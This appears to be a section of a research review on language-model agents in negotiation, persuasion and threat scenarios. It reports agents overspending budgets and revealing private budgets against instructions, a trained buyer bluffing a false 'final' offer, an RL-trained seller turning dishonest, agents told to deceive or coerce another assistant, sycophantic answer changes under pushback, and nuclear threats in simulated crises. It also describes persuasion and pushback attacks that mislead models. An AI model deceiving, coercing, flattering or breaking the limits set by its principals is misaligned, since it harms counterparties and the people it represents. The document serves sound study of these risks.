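Good negotiators find out what the other side cares about and use it to bargain. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do this when they buy and sell a car. The two agents had to settle ten terms, including price, delivery, colour and warranty, and each had its own priorities. In some conditions, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other's preferences. The main experiments used Qwen3-235B with reasoning on and ran 100 negotiations per condition.

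The table gives each side's average result, on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is its ideal deal.

| Who knew the other's preferences | Buyer | Seller | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. The seller's result fell by 0.044, which is less than twice its margin of error, so the information may not have hurt the seller. But it clearly did not give the seller the large advantage one would expect. The averages also seem to cover only completed deals. If failed negotiations count as 0, the informed seller's average falls from about 0.39 to 0.31.

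The reasoning traces show that the agents understood the information. By the middle of a negotiation, over 70% of what informed buyers had written about the seller's main priorities was correct. Sellers built up a similar picture more slowly. They then tended to move their offers toward what they thought the buyer wanted without getting anything important in return. When the two sides wanted different options, such as for the interior or warranty, the buyer got its choice 63–91% of the time. Sellers who conceded on the model or the interior did not get a noticeably higher price.

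The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. A counterpart who knows this can exploit it by opening with an extreme offer.

Cosentino and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by making both agents state, before each offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in return. This produced more orderly offers but no better deals. Among informed agents, failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%. The planning prompts in *PieArena* helped some models, but those prompts covered both sides' interests and the tactics for each round, while this template covered only a single exchange. The two studies also used different models and exercises, so the prompts may not fully explain the different results.

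*TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of 13 negotiating agents, found a similar gap between knowledge and results. Grok 4.20 was the most accurate at identifying what kind of counterpart it faced but captured only a middling amount of surplus. All the models did worse when the counterpart's messages contained useful clues about its position. The leading models' beliefs about the counterpart did not become more accurate over ten rounds.

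In the guessing games described earlier, models often predicted an opponent's action correctly and then failed to respond well, so this weakness is not specific to negotiation. But Cosentino and colleagues did not test agents with reasoning switched off, and those agents might have understood less and bargained even worse.

### Overpaying and broken budgets

An agent that spends someone else's money can do harm even when nobody tries to exploit it. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models buy and sell 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Buyers had budgets from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. The buyers' instructions were to get the lowest price they could and to reject anything over budget.

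| Model | Type | Purchases over budget | Sales below cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Non-reasoning | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Non-reasoning | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | Non-reasoning | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | Reasoning | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Non-reasoning | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | Non-reasoning | 6.25% | 5.75% |
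| Qwen2.5-7B | Non-reasoning | 11.76% | 7.91% |

The three reasoning models were the best at refusing to sell at a loss, but not at staying within a budget. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded its budget about three times as often as DeepSeek-V3, although both rates were low. The older and smaller models did worst.

Some buyers with generous budgets paid more than the retail price. This often happened after the seller asked about the budget and the buyer revealed it, despite instructions to keep it private unless necessary. The seller then based its price on the budget, and the buyer accepted. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini never overpaid in this way. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 are not reasoning models, so an agent doesn't need reasoning training to avoid this mistake.

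A large budget also made buyers bargain less persistently. They tended to accept any price within the budget, and their discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller with the largest budget than with the smallest. A seller can profit from this tendency without any clever tactics.

The study also estimated how much it costs to have the weaker agent. The baseline is the average price when DeepSeek-R1 was both buyer and seller, across 39 products that every pairing traded.

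| Weaker model | Price when it bought from DeepSeek-R1 | Price when it sold to DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2% higher | 14% lower |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2% higher | 8% lower |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1% higher | 7% lower |

The figures for sellers measure lost revenue. Sellers lose a larger share of their profit, because the goods cost them the same as before. A seller who paid $80 for an item and sells it for $86 instead of $100 loses 14% of the revenue but 70% of the profit.

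Part of DeepSeek-R1's advantage may come from its reasoning, but it is also much larger than either Qwen model and newer than GPT-3.5. Over the whole experiment, GPT-4.1 made the most profit as a seller, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning model o3 was the best at holding out for a high price, but it completed too few sales to match their profits.

### Training an agent to bargain

The reasoning training described for DeepSeek-R1 rewarded correct answers. Liu and colleagues instead trained a non-reasoning Qwen3-30B model as a buyer on 802 products, using the buyer's share of the surplus as the reward. They used the same type of reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

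At the start of training, the agent offered nearly its whole budget. Within about 12 rounds of training, it had learned to open with very low offers, but sellers then often refused to deal, and its reward stopped rising. It raised its opening offers somewhat and reached more deals. Later it lowered its opening offers again without losing deals, because it had learned to keep the seller negotiating for more turns.

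With a budget of $56 for one product, the untrained model opened at $50 and raised its offer to $56 on its second turn, which left it no surplus. The trained agent opened at $10, moved to $25 and then $30, wrote that it could "go no higher", and bought the item for $30.

| Buyer | Deals reached | Share of surplus when a deal was reached | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before training | 73.4% | 23.9% | 0.013 |
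| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 91.8% | 43.8% | 0.402 |
| Qwen3-30B after training | 92.0% | 83.9% | 0.766 |

Training improved the buyer's results far more than turning on reasoning did for any model in the same test. The improvement also carried over to a seller the agent had not faced in training. Against GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort, the trained agent earned 0.408, more than twice GPT-5.4's own 0.182 as a buyer. The exact figure is doubtful, because the paper gives 0.408 as both the reward and the share in completed deals, which should differ because a quarter of the negotiations failed. If 0.408 is the share, the reward would be about 0.31, still well above GPT-5.4's.

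Liu and colleagues also claim that general reasoning models often collapse when the seller is hostile. They tested this with sellers that begged, insulted the buyer, or refused almost every offer.

| Buyer | Ordinary seller | Begging | Insulting | Unyielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 0.354 | 0.345 | 0.089 | −0.019 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 0.402 | 0.380 | 0.126 | −0.001 |
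| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 0.324 | 0.283 | 0.073 | −0.019 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.342 | 0.290 | 0.067 | −0.069 |
| Trained Qwen3-30B | 0.766 | 0.695 | 0.499 | 0.117 |

Against the begging seller, GPT-5.4 with reasoning lost only 5% of its usual reward, less than the trained agent's 9%, so "collapse" is too strong a word for that case. The insulting seller cut GPT-5.4's reward by more than two thirds and the trained agent's by about a third. Only the unyielding seller reduced the reasoning models' reward to zero or slightly below, and it also cut the trained agent's by 85%.

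Reasoning did not cause these losses, since GPT-5.4 did slightly worse against all three sellers without it. A reward of zero is also no worse than walking away. But when GPT-5.4 bought from the unyielding seller, it kept less than 2% of the surplus, so it paid almost its entire budget. Any seller who knows that a buyer will do this has a reason to refuse to lower the price.

The trained agent may also be exploitable, because its final offers can be bluffs. It had another $26 to spend when it wrote that $30 was its limit. Untrained models bluff too, and *PieArena* reports lie rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5.2. A seller who had studied the trained agent could ignore its "final" offer and hold out for more. None of the sellers in these tests had learned from earlier negotiations with it, so its high rewards do not show how much such a seller could gain.

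## Does reasoning protect an agent from persuasion and false claims?

A bluff, such as the false "final" offer from Liu and colleagues' trained buyer, works only if the other side believes it. An agent that disregards every claim can't be bluffed, but it also misses true information, such as a used car's genuine repair record.

### Telling persuasion from correction

Probability theory gives a standard for how far a message should change an agent's mind:

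odds after = odds before × P(message if the agent is right) / P(message if the agent is wrong).

Suppose an agent is 80% sure of its answer to a yes-or-no question (odds of 4 to 1), and the counterpart objects. If the counterpart objects to 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, the odds fall to 4 × 0.1/0.9, or 4 to 9. The agent is now only 31% sure and should change its answer. If the counterpart would have objected whether the answer was right or wrong, the odds stay at 4 to 1. A counterpart with opposing interests is often closer to the second case.

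Huang and Zhang (2026) note in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* that some researchers use a Bayesian standard like this one to score models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth. Most experiments use simpler methods.

One way to test whether a model resists persuasion is to keep only the questions it first answers correctly, as *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) does for questions about images. Any later change of answer is a mistake. But a model that ignored everyone would get a perfect score, so this method can't distinguish good judgement from stubbornness.

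Another approach is to count both the correct answers that models abandon and the wrong ones they correct. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six models whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and then had a user claim the opposite of whatever the model had said. The models abandoned a correct judgement in 19.4% of trials and corrected a wrong one in 6.1%. Because the user always disagreed, the objection gave the models no evidence that their judgement was wrong. The exact rates are doubtful because they imply that accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points, while the paper reports a fall of 6.3.

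Models also change some answers without pressure. Huang and Zhang therefore replay each conversation with the user's objection deleted and subtract the changes that still occur. In some of their arithmetic tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about 26% of its answers when it was asked again without an objection.

The wording of the objection also matters. A fairly confident opposing opinion moved GPT-5 mini by 38.1 points and Haiku by 13.1. A mild challenge that named no alternative moved GPT-5 mini by only 4.7 points but Haiku by 21.7. A model that changes little under one kind of pressure may therefore change much more under another.

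### Does thinking make a target harder to persuade?

In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models try to persuade one another. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Hunyuan-7B could run with thinking on or off. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini are reasoning models, while Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B are not.

The objective questions came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The persuader had to assume that a particular wrong answer was true and argue for it. The target saw this argument as another participant's reply and had to answer with a single letter. Zhao and colleagues used only questions that the target had first answered correctly, and defined the persuasion rate as

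(cases in which the target adopts the persuader's answer) / (all cases).

A target that switches to some other wrong answer does not count as persuaded.

Turning on the target's thinking lowered the persuasion rate by an average of 3.4 points when persuaders sent only their final argument, and by 10.4 points when they also sent their thinking. But sending that thinking raised the persuasion rate by about 21 points on average, so the target's own thinking offset only part of that increase. Telling the two non-reasoning models to think step by step helped slightly.

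Weaker models were generally easier to persuade, but stronger models were not much better at persuading. In Zhang and colleagues' negotiations, by contrast, more capable models took more from weaker ones.

The evidence is weaker for subjective questions. Zhao and colleagues tested models on 1,000 claims that a target could support, oppose or stay neutral on, and found that models were easier to persuade on these claims than on objective questions. In a follow-up test, targets rated their agreement from 1 to 5. The table shows how far Hunyuan moved, where 0 means no change and 1 means it moved all the way to the persuader's position.

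| Persuader | Hunyuan, thinking off | Hunyuan, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Hunyuan, thinking off | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Hunyuan, thinking on | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Zhao and colleagues cite the first row as evidence that thinking also protects targets on subjective questions, but thinking made almost no difference against the other three persuaders. Changing an opinion is also not necessarily a mistake when the question has no correct answer.

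### Persuasion by padding

Sending the persuader's thinking to the target might help persuade it because the thinking contains good arguments, or because it makes the message longer. To test these explanations, Zhao and colleagues replaced the thinking with other text, using Hunyuan with thinking on as the persuader and Qwen2.5-7B as the target.

| Sent along with the argument | Persuasion rate |
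|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own thinking | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Gemini's thinking about the same question | 32.4% |

Meaningless padding produced about four fifths of the gain from real thinking, and a repeated conclusion did better than real thinking.

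Further tests found that longer text and a plainly stated conclusion each raised the persuasion rate, but repeating the conclusion added almost nothing. Padding of 20 tokens raised the rate only to 47.0%, while 1,000 tokens raised it to 67.8%. Twenty tokens of the conclusion raised it to 62.3%. Stating the conclusion once, at the start of a block of padding as long as the average thinking text, produced a rate of 73.4%, and stating it ten times produced 74.1%. By contrast, *The Psychology of Falsehood* (2025), a survey of misinformation research, describes earlier experiments in which repeating a false claim made most models more likely to accept it.

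The content of the message still had some effect, since Gemini's thinking reduced persuasion to well below the starting rate. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to flawed or contradictory reasoning. The thinking may also have included doubts about the wrong answer Gemini had to defend, which would have given the target a good reason to keep its own answer.

These results come from a single pair of models, and the target was a small model that did not reason. They don't show whether a target that reasons first would be less influenced by length.

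Other evidence also suggests that models judge arguments partly by their appearance. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) reports that models give more weight than people do to credibility signals and to how closely an argument's wording matches the topic. Huang and Zhang found that a written rationale made a model's earlier answer slightly more resistant to pressure, by 3.1 points on average. A text of the same length that claimed careful deliberation but gave no argument had much of the same effect.

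### Telling the target to be suspicious

Zhao and colleagues also tried a defence that changes only the prompt. They instructed the target to identify misleading or irrelevant statements in the other participant's message, explain why these should not affect its reasoning, and then answer from the facts and its own knowledge. With Llama 3 8B as the persuader, this clearly lowered the persuasion rate for several targets, which kept their original answers more often.

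The improvement may partly come from the written analysis, because the ordinary prompt allowed no explanation. The test also included only arguments for wrong answers, so an instruction to ignore the other participant would also have seemed to work very well. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt can keep a model from changing its mind when it should. An agent that used it in a negotiation might dismiss true statements about a product.

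A counterpart can sometimes persuade a resistant target by persuading other agents first. On subjective questions, Llama persuaded DeepSeek-R1 directly in 10.9% of cases. The rate rose to 31.7% when the argument passed through two other agents, each restating it in its own words, but was only 21.2% with three. On objective questions, the rate was 8.2% both directly and through two agents, and 5.7% through three.

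### Repeated pushback

A counterpart can also simply keep objecting. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested Qwen3-32B on the same questions with thinking on and off. After its first answer, the model faced eight challenges in random order. None contained new evidence, and they included "Are you sure?", appeals to experts, and suggestions of a specific wrong answer.

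| Questions | Thinking | Changed a right answer to a wrong one | Text still reached the right answer at the first such change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Off | 30.1% | 12.8% |
| General knowledge | On | 12.0% | 50.7% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder) | Off | 37.1% | 14.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder) | On | 17.5% | 50.0% |

Thinking cut the number of answer changes by more than half, which is strong evidence that it helps this model resist pressure. But in about half of the remaining failures, the model reached the right answer in its reasoning and then gave the wrong one. In one example, the user asked "Are you sure?" about where tonsil tissue occurs. The model worked through the options again, concluded that the answer was C, and replied D.

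Multiplying the two columns gives a rough rate for each kind of failure. On the general knowledge questions, thinking reduced changes in which the text no longer supported the right answer from about 26% to 6%. Changes in which the text still supported it rose from about 4% to 6%.

The model seems to switch to the wrong answer after it finishes reasoning. When Li and colleagues tested the model at the end of its reasoning, the correct letter was still the most likely next token in 84% of the cases where the reasoning was correct but the final answer was wrong. The failures were concentrated in rounds where the user had suggested a specific wrong answer. Making the model rewrite its answer to match its reasoning did not help, and it lowered accuracy on the general knowledge questions by 2.6 points, apparently because the reasoning also mentioned the user's suggestion.

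Correct reasoning does not protect an agent that buys or sells if its answer does not follow from that reasoning. A buyer that concludes a price is too high but accepts it anyway still overpays.

Comparisons between different models give more mixed results. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), Li, Krishnan and Padman tested nine reasoning models with the same kind of pushback, and eight were more consistent than the non-reasoning GPT-4o. The exception, Claude 4.5, had the highest initial accuracy (94.9%) but averaged 86.3% under pressure, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o. Naming a specific wrong answer was the first or second most effective tactic against every model.

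In Jittham's study, three reasoning models abandoned correct judgements in 17.3% of trials, compared with 21.5% for three non-reasoning models from the same companies, a difference that could be due to chance. *Reasoning Models Are More Easily Gaslighted Than You Think* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the accuracy of o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash on image questions fell by an average of 25–29% after a user falsely told them they were wrong. This shows that reasoning models can be badly misled, but not that they do worse than other models.

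### When reasoning leads to the wrong answer

Reasoning can also make a model more likely to accept a false suggestion. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six models questions in which either the user or "a Stanford professor" suggested a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without the suggestion. Each cell gives the rate for direct answers, then the rate with a chain-of-thought prompt.

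| Model | User's suggestion | Professor's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% → 17.2% | 16.0% → 25.1% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% → 1.3% | 21.8% → 11.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9% → 14.5% | 50.4% → 23.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% → 23.9% | 77.3% → 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3% → 8.2% | 83.9% → 20.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% → 25.1% | 50.7% → 18.4% |

Reasoning helped five of the six models, often by a large margin, but it roughly doubled the effect of the user's suggestion on Claude. Claude had less to gain from reasoning because it was among the most resistant models when it answered directly, but this does not explain why it got worse. The o3-mini row also differs from the others because o3-mini is a reasoning model, and the prompt only changed whether it wrote out its steps in the reply.

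Feng and colleagues measured whether the internal states of the three open models, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, favoured the original answer or the suggested one at ten points in the chain of thought. When reasoning led a model to accept a false suggestion it would otherwise have rejected, its internal state favoured the original answer at first and gradually shifted toward the suggestion.

When a suggestion swayed the model on an objective question, the most common sign was an abrupt change at the end, after reasoning that had supported a different answer or none. Less often, the model made a calculation error or invented a fact that fitted the suggestion. On subjective questions, it usually listed only the advantages of the suggested option. When the model resisted a suggestion, its reasoning usually didn't mention it.

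An example from Zhao and colleagues shows how a persuader's argument can change the question a target reasons about. The target was asked which animals' influenza viruses had caused most pandemics. The persuader argued for humans because a virus must adapt to people before it can spread among them. In its reasoning trace, the target repeated this argument, reasoned at length about how pandemics spread instead of where the viruses came from, and settled on humans.

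### False statements in bargaining

The experiments above mostly used exam questions, on which a model can check a claim against what it learned in training. A buyer usually can't check a seller's claim about its own costs this way. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) studied such claims in negotiations over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller sent a message and an offer at the same time, and they traded once the buyer's offer was at least as high as the seller's.

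In some negotiations, one side knew both reservation prices and the other knew only its own and the range its counterpart's fell in. The informed side was often misleading. For example, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that would have accepted $1.29 described $1.95 as a "fair price".

GPT-5.2 then rated the uninformed side's credulity from 0 (very distrustful) to 4 (fully trusting). The table also shows the uninformed side's share of the surplus, counting failed negotiations as 0.

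| Model | Reasoning mode | Credulity as buyer | Credulity as seller | Share as buyer | Share as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Off | 2.58 | 2.59 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Off | 2.28 | 2.61 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 2.25 | 2.35 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | On | 2.31 | 2.51 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | On | 2.48 | 2.69 | 58% | 64% |

Models with reasoning on and models with it off showed no clear difference in credulity. The comparison is a weak test, because no model played in both modes and each negotiated only with a copy of itself. The prompt also apparently asked every model to reason before replying, and a second automated judge agreed only loosely with GPT-5.2 about credulity. The experiment therefore does not establish whether reasoning makes an agent more or less likely to believe a seller's false statements.

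The uninformed side was mildly gullible but still got more than half of the surplus with every model. It did not know the other side's limit and opened with an offer beyond it about two thirds of the time. The informed side opened less aggressively and conceded more. Informed GPT-5.2 sellers got better prices when the researchers removed their misleading messages.

A counterpart trained to maximise its profit was much more dangerous. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B as a seller against an untrained copy. Under the more aggressive of their two training methods, the seller became much less honest, and the average price rose slightly above the most the buyer should have paid. The buyer's share of the surplus in completed deals fell from 63% to about −3%. The seller's messages helped it close these deals. Without the messages, the share of negotiations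 that ended in a deal fell from 76% to 30%.

The buyer knew its own limit and had to offer more than that to pay such a price, so it could have avoided the loss without detecting any lies. Both sides had reasoning switched off. Reasoning might well prevent this mistake, since it made over-budget offers much rarer for the larger Qwen3-30B in Liu and colleagues' negotiations.

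## Do reasoning agents give in to threats, and should they?

A threat is a declared intention to harm someone unless they meet a demand. Unlike a false claim, which works only if its target believes it, a threat can work even when it is true. An agent that correctly judges its counterpart to be serious still has to decide whether to comply, and the response that minimizes its immediate losses may encourage more threats.

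### When giving in costs less than refusing

Suppose a counterpart demands $40 from an agent and threatens to cause $100 of damage if it refuses. The agent believes there is a 60% chance that the counterpart will follow through. Refusing costs 0.6 × $100 = $60 on average, so the agent saves $20 by giving in. In general, giving in is cheaper when

demand < (chance that the counterpart follows through) × harm.

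With these amounts, the agent should give in whenever it puts the chance above 40%.

The formula assumes that paying removes the danger. If there is a 25% chance that the counterpart takes the money and causes the damage anyway, giving in costs $40 + $25 = $65 on average, and refusing is better. The agent therefore has to estimate how much a payment would lower the chance of harm, which is much harder than the arithmetic.

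An agent should never give in to a threat that it recognises as a bluff, or to one that would not harm it if carried out. Giving in to a harmless threat is the clearer mistake, because the agent can avoid it without guessing whether the counterpart would follow through.

### The cost of a reputation for giving in

Suppose five counterparts could each make this threat. If they know the agent gives in, all five will make the threat and the agent will lose $200 in total, but some may not try if they know it refuses.

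| Agent's known policy | Threats it receives | Average total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gives in | 5 | $200 |
| Refuses | 5 | $300 |
| Refuses | 3 | $180 |
| Refuses | 0 | $0 |

Refusing is the better policy here only if it deters at least two of the five threats.

Whether it does depends on what a threat costs the counterpart. Suppose that causing the damage costs the counterpart $20, and that it follows through after 60% of refusals. If the agent gives in with probability *y*, the counterpart expects to gain

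40*y* − 0.6 × 20 × (1 − *y*) = 52*y* − 12.

This is positive only if *y* is above about 23%, so such threats would be unprofitable against an agent that gave in to one in five. A counterpart that only bluffs is harder to deter, because it loses nothing when the agent refuses and profits from any agent that sometimes gives in.

As with extortion strategies in repeated games, refusal pays only if the counterpart can adapt or others will learn how the agent behaved.

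### Should an agent judge acts or policies?

Once a threat has arrived, the agent can no longer prevent it. If nobody will learn how the agent responds, refusing costs $60 on average and brings no benefit, while giving in costs $40. Under causal decision theory, which judges each act by its effects, the agent should therefore pay.

The case for judging policies rather than single choices is that an agent's policy affects which threats it receives. The counterpart probably made its threat because it expected this agent to give in. An agent disposed to refuse would have received fewer threats, so the disposition can be worth having even though each refusal, taken alone, is a loss. Updateless decision theory applies this idea to every choice, so an agent that uses it follows the policy it judges would have been best before it knew what situation it would face.

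Both sides can agree that an agent benefits from committing to refuse threats before any arrive. They disagree about an agent that faces a threat without having made that commitment. A defender of judging single acts would tell it to give in now and commit to refusing future threats. A defender of judging policies would reply that an agent that reasons this way attracts threats. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, notes that some people think updateless decision theory removes the need for commitments in the usual sense. DiGiovanni sets that question aside and treats the decision to follow the theory as a commitment.

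The dispute matters less to a company developing a language model. Training shapes how the model will respond to threats in general, so the company is choosing a policy whichever theory is right.

A well-known policy of refusing threats does not deter a counterpart that ignores how the agent behaves, such as a program that sends everyone the same threat. Refusing is also riskier when the threatened harm is severe. If the damage were $10,000 instead of $100, refusing a single threat would cost the agent $6,000 on average, 30 times as much as giving in to all five.

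### Binding commitments

If the agent refuses, causing the damage would cost the counterpart $20 and gain it nothing, so a counterpart that cares only about this one encounter should back down. An agent that reasons this far ahead may conclude that the threat is empty and refuse. Reasoning would then make the agent harder to coerce, unless the counterpart had made itself unable to back down.

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote the classic work on such commitments. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises his view that a threat's credibility depends on communicating resolve and limiting one's own future options. For example, a counterpart could set up a program that automatically causes the damage if the money does not arrive by noon. The agent can also limit its own options by giving up its ability to pay.

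If both do this, the agent loses $100 and the counterpart loses $20. Rejecting a low offer in an ultimatum game likewise leaves both players with nothing. A commitment therefore helps a player only if the other side learns of it while still able to change course.

DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems may be able to make commitments that people cannot, including conditional ones. In DiGiovanni's model, each agent eventually commits to a program that decides how it will bargain and can take the other agent's program into account. For example, Alice's program might check whether it can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept her demands if she held firm. If it can, she demands everything. Otherwise, she accepts no less than half, and fights if they cannot agree.

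If Bob always gives in to Alice, he receives nothing. If he insists on half, and his program makes this clear, he receives half. But if he insists on 70%, they fight. Alice's program exploits opponents who give in, but it doesn't fight every opponent who stands firm.

An agent might even gain by refusing to learn the other's commitments. If Bob knows that Alice cannot see his commitments, he has less reason to commit to an extreme demand, because it cannot influence her. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky, since Bob might do the same and the two could make incompatible demands. The model covers only two agents at a time, so it leaves out the reputational effects described above.

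An agent must recognise threats to refuse them. "Pay me $40 or I will damage your shop" is a threat, while "Pay me $40 and I will repair your shop" is an offer. A supplier who will stop deliveries unless the price rises could be making either, depending on whether the customer was already entitled to those deliveries. An agent that mistakes an offer for a threat may miss a beneficial deal. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a forthcoming study by Julia Karbing, Philip Torr and Lewis Hammond of how language model agents reason about threats and offers.

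### Giving in to pointless threats

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, used GPT-4 to help write 101 scenarios in which someone threatens a person or business. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys a listing in its online directory. Each scenario also has a pointless version, in which the threatened act, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, would not hurt the target. The researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario, both with and without asking for a chain of thought.

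In early tests, some models seemed never to give in to any threat. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. By the rule above, giving in to the pointless threats avoided no harm, and a counterpart could exploit such a model without finding anything its user cares about.

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that pointless threats are rare in the text that models learn from. When someone in a story demands $100 and threatens to bake nine very salty loaves of bread if refused, they probably have a reason to think the target will mind. A model may therefore assume that any threat matters to someone. Some models also gave in to some pointless threats because they misread "burning money" as a figure of speech for wasting it.

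The researchers then rewrote the prompts to produce a mixture of giving in and refusing, which they needed for their main experiment, and told the models not to give in to pointless threats. The resulting rates, with or without a chain of thought, therefore partly reflect the instructions. They don't show whether reasoning makes a model more willing to give in when nobody has told it how to treat threats. The models were also old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so the results may not apply to those in use at the end of 2026.

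### Threats over a meeting time

Smith and colleagues tested newer models on a more ordinary dispute. Two AI assistants, each working for a different team leader, had to agree on one of eight hourly slots for a meeting. Each leader's preferred slot clashed with one of the other's appointments, but exactly one slot was always acceptable to both. Six models served as the influencing agent and three as the target.

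The influencing agent scored 1 for its preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for a costly slot or no deal. Depending on the condition, it was instructed to represent its leader fairly or to win the preferred slot by persuasion, deception or coercion. In the coercion condition, it could place a negative review on the other leader's professional record or report the other assistant for misconduct. The target learned of any such action on its next turn.

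| Instruction | Won preferred slot | No deal | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate fairly | 2.7% | 0% | 0.511 |
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% | 0.506 |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% | 0.782 |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% | 0.544 |

Deception worked best and led to far fewer failed negotiations than persuasion or coercion. Persuasion and coercion led to getting the preferred slot much more often than fair negotiation did, but so many of those negotiations failed that the average score hardly changed.

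The coercion results are not directly comparable with the others. Agents in that condition could not concede, and a configuration error ended their negotiations after 8 messages instead of 12. Every coercive negotiation without a deal stopped at this limit, so some targets might have given in later. Smith and colleagues therefore regard the measured effect of coercion as a minimum.

The results also varied greatly between targets. The scores below are approximate, because they come from rounded percentages.

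| Target | Gave up the slot under coercion | No deal under coercion | Influencer's score: fair | Influencer's score: coercive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13% | 83% | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 26% | 0.54 | 0.74 |

Agents gained by coercing Gemma and GPT-5.4 mini, which usually gave in, but an agent that tried to coerce Claude did much worse than one that negotiated fairly. A counterpart that knew these results would have a reason to coerce the first two models but compromise with Claude, which is the effect a policy of refusal should have.

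Refusing also lost Claude little on the experiment's scale, because a target scores 0 whether it accepts the slot that clashes with its leader's appointment or ends up with no meeting. But the scale doesn't count the damage from a bad review, and a real team leader might prefer an inconvenient meeting to none.

It is hard to tell how much of the coercive agents' success came from threats. These agents almost never moved from their preferred slot, and a target might give in to such stubbornness even without a threat. Two of the six influencing models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, hardly ever made a threat even when told to coerce. Negotiations that involved coercive tactics ended with lower scores than fair ones, but this may be because agents turned to those tactics after the target had refused.

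Both assistants used medium reasoning effort in every condition, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning explains why some models resisted coercion and others didn't. In three other settings, where the target reviewed a request with its reasoning switched off, coercion had a smaller and less consistent effect than persuasion or deception.

### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

Models might behave differently when more is at stake than a meeting slot. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither model saw the other's choice before making its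 own.

The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. After the other 73%, they either escalated or stayed at the same level, so the 27% figure alone does not support the conclusion in the paper's abstract that threats tend to provoke escalation. To know whether the threats had any effect, one would also need to know how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened.

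Even when an agent used nuclear weapons, its opponent de-escalated only 18% of the time according to the main text, or 14% according to an appendix.

GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and Claude made only 34, but their threats succeeded at almost the same rate. GPT-5.2 often failed to follow through on its threats, and its opponents' reasoning reflected this. Claude, for example, concluded that GPT-5.2's repeated retreats undermined its warnings. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its matches against the other models.

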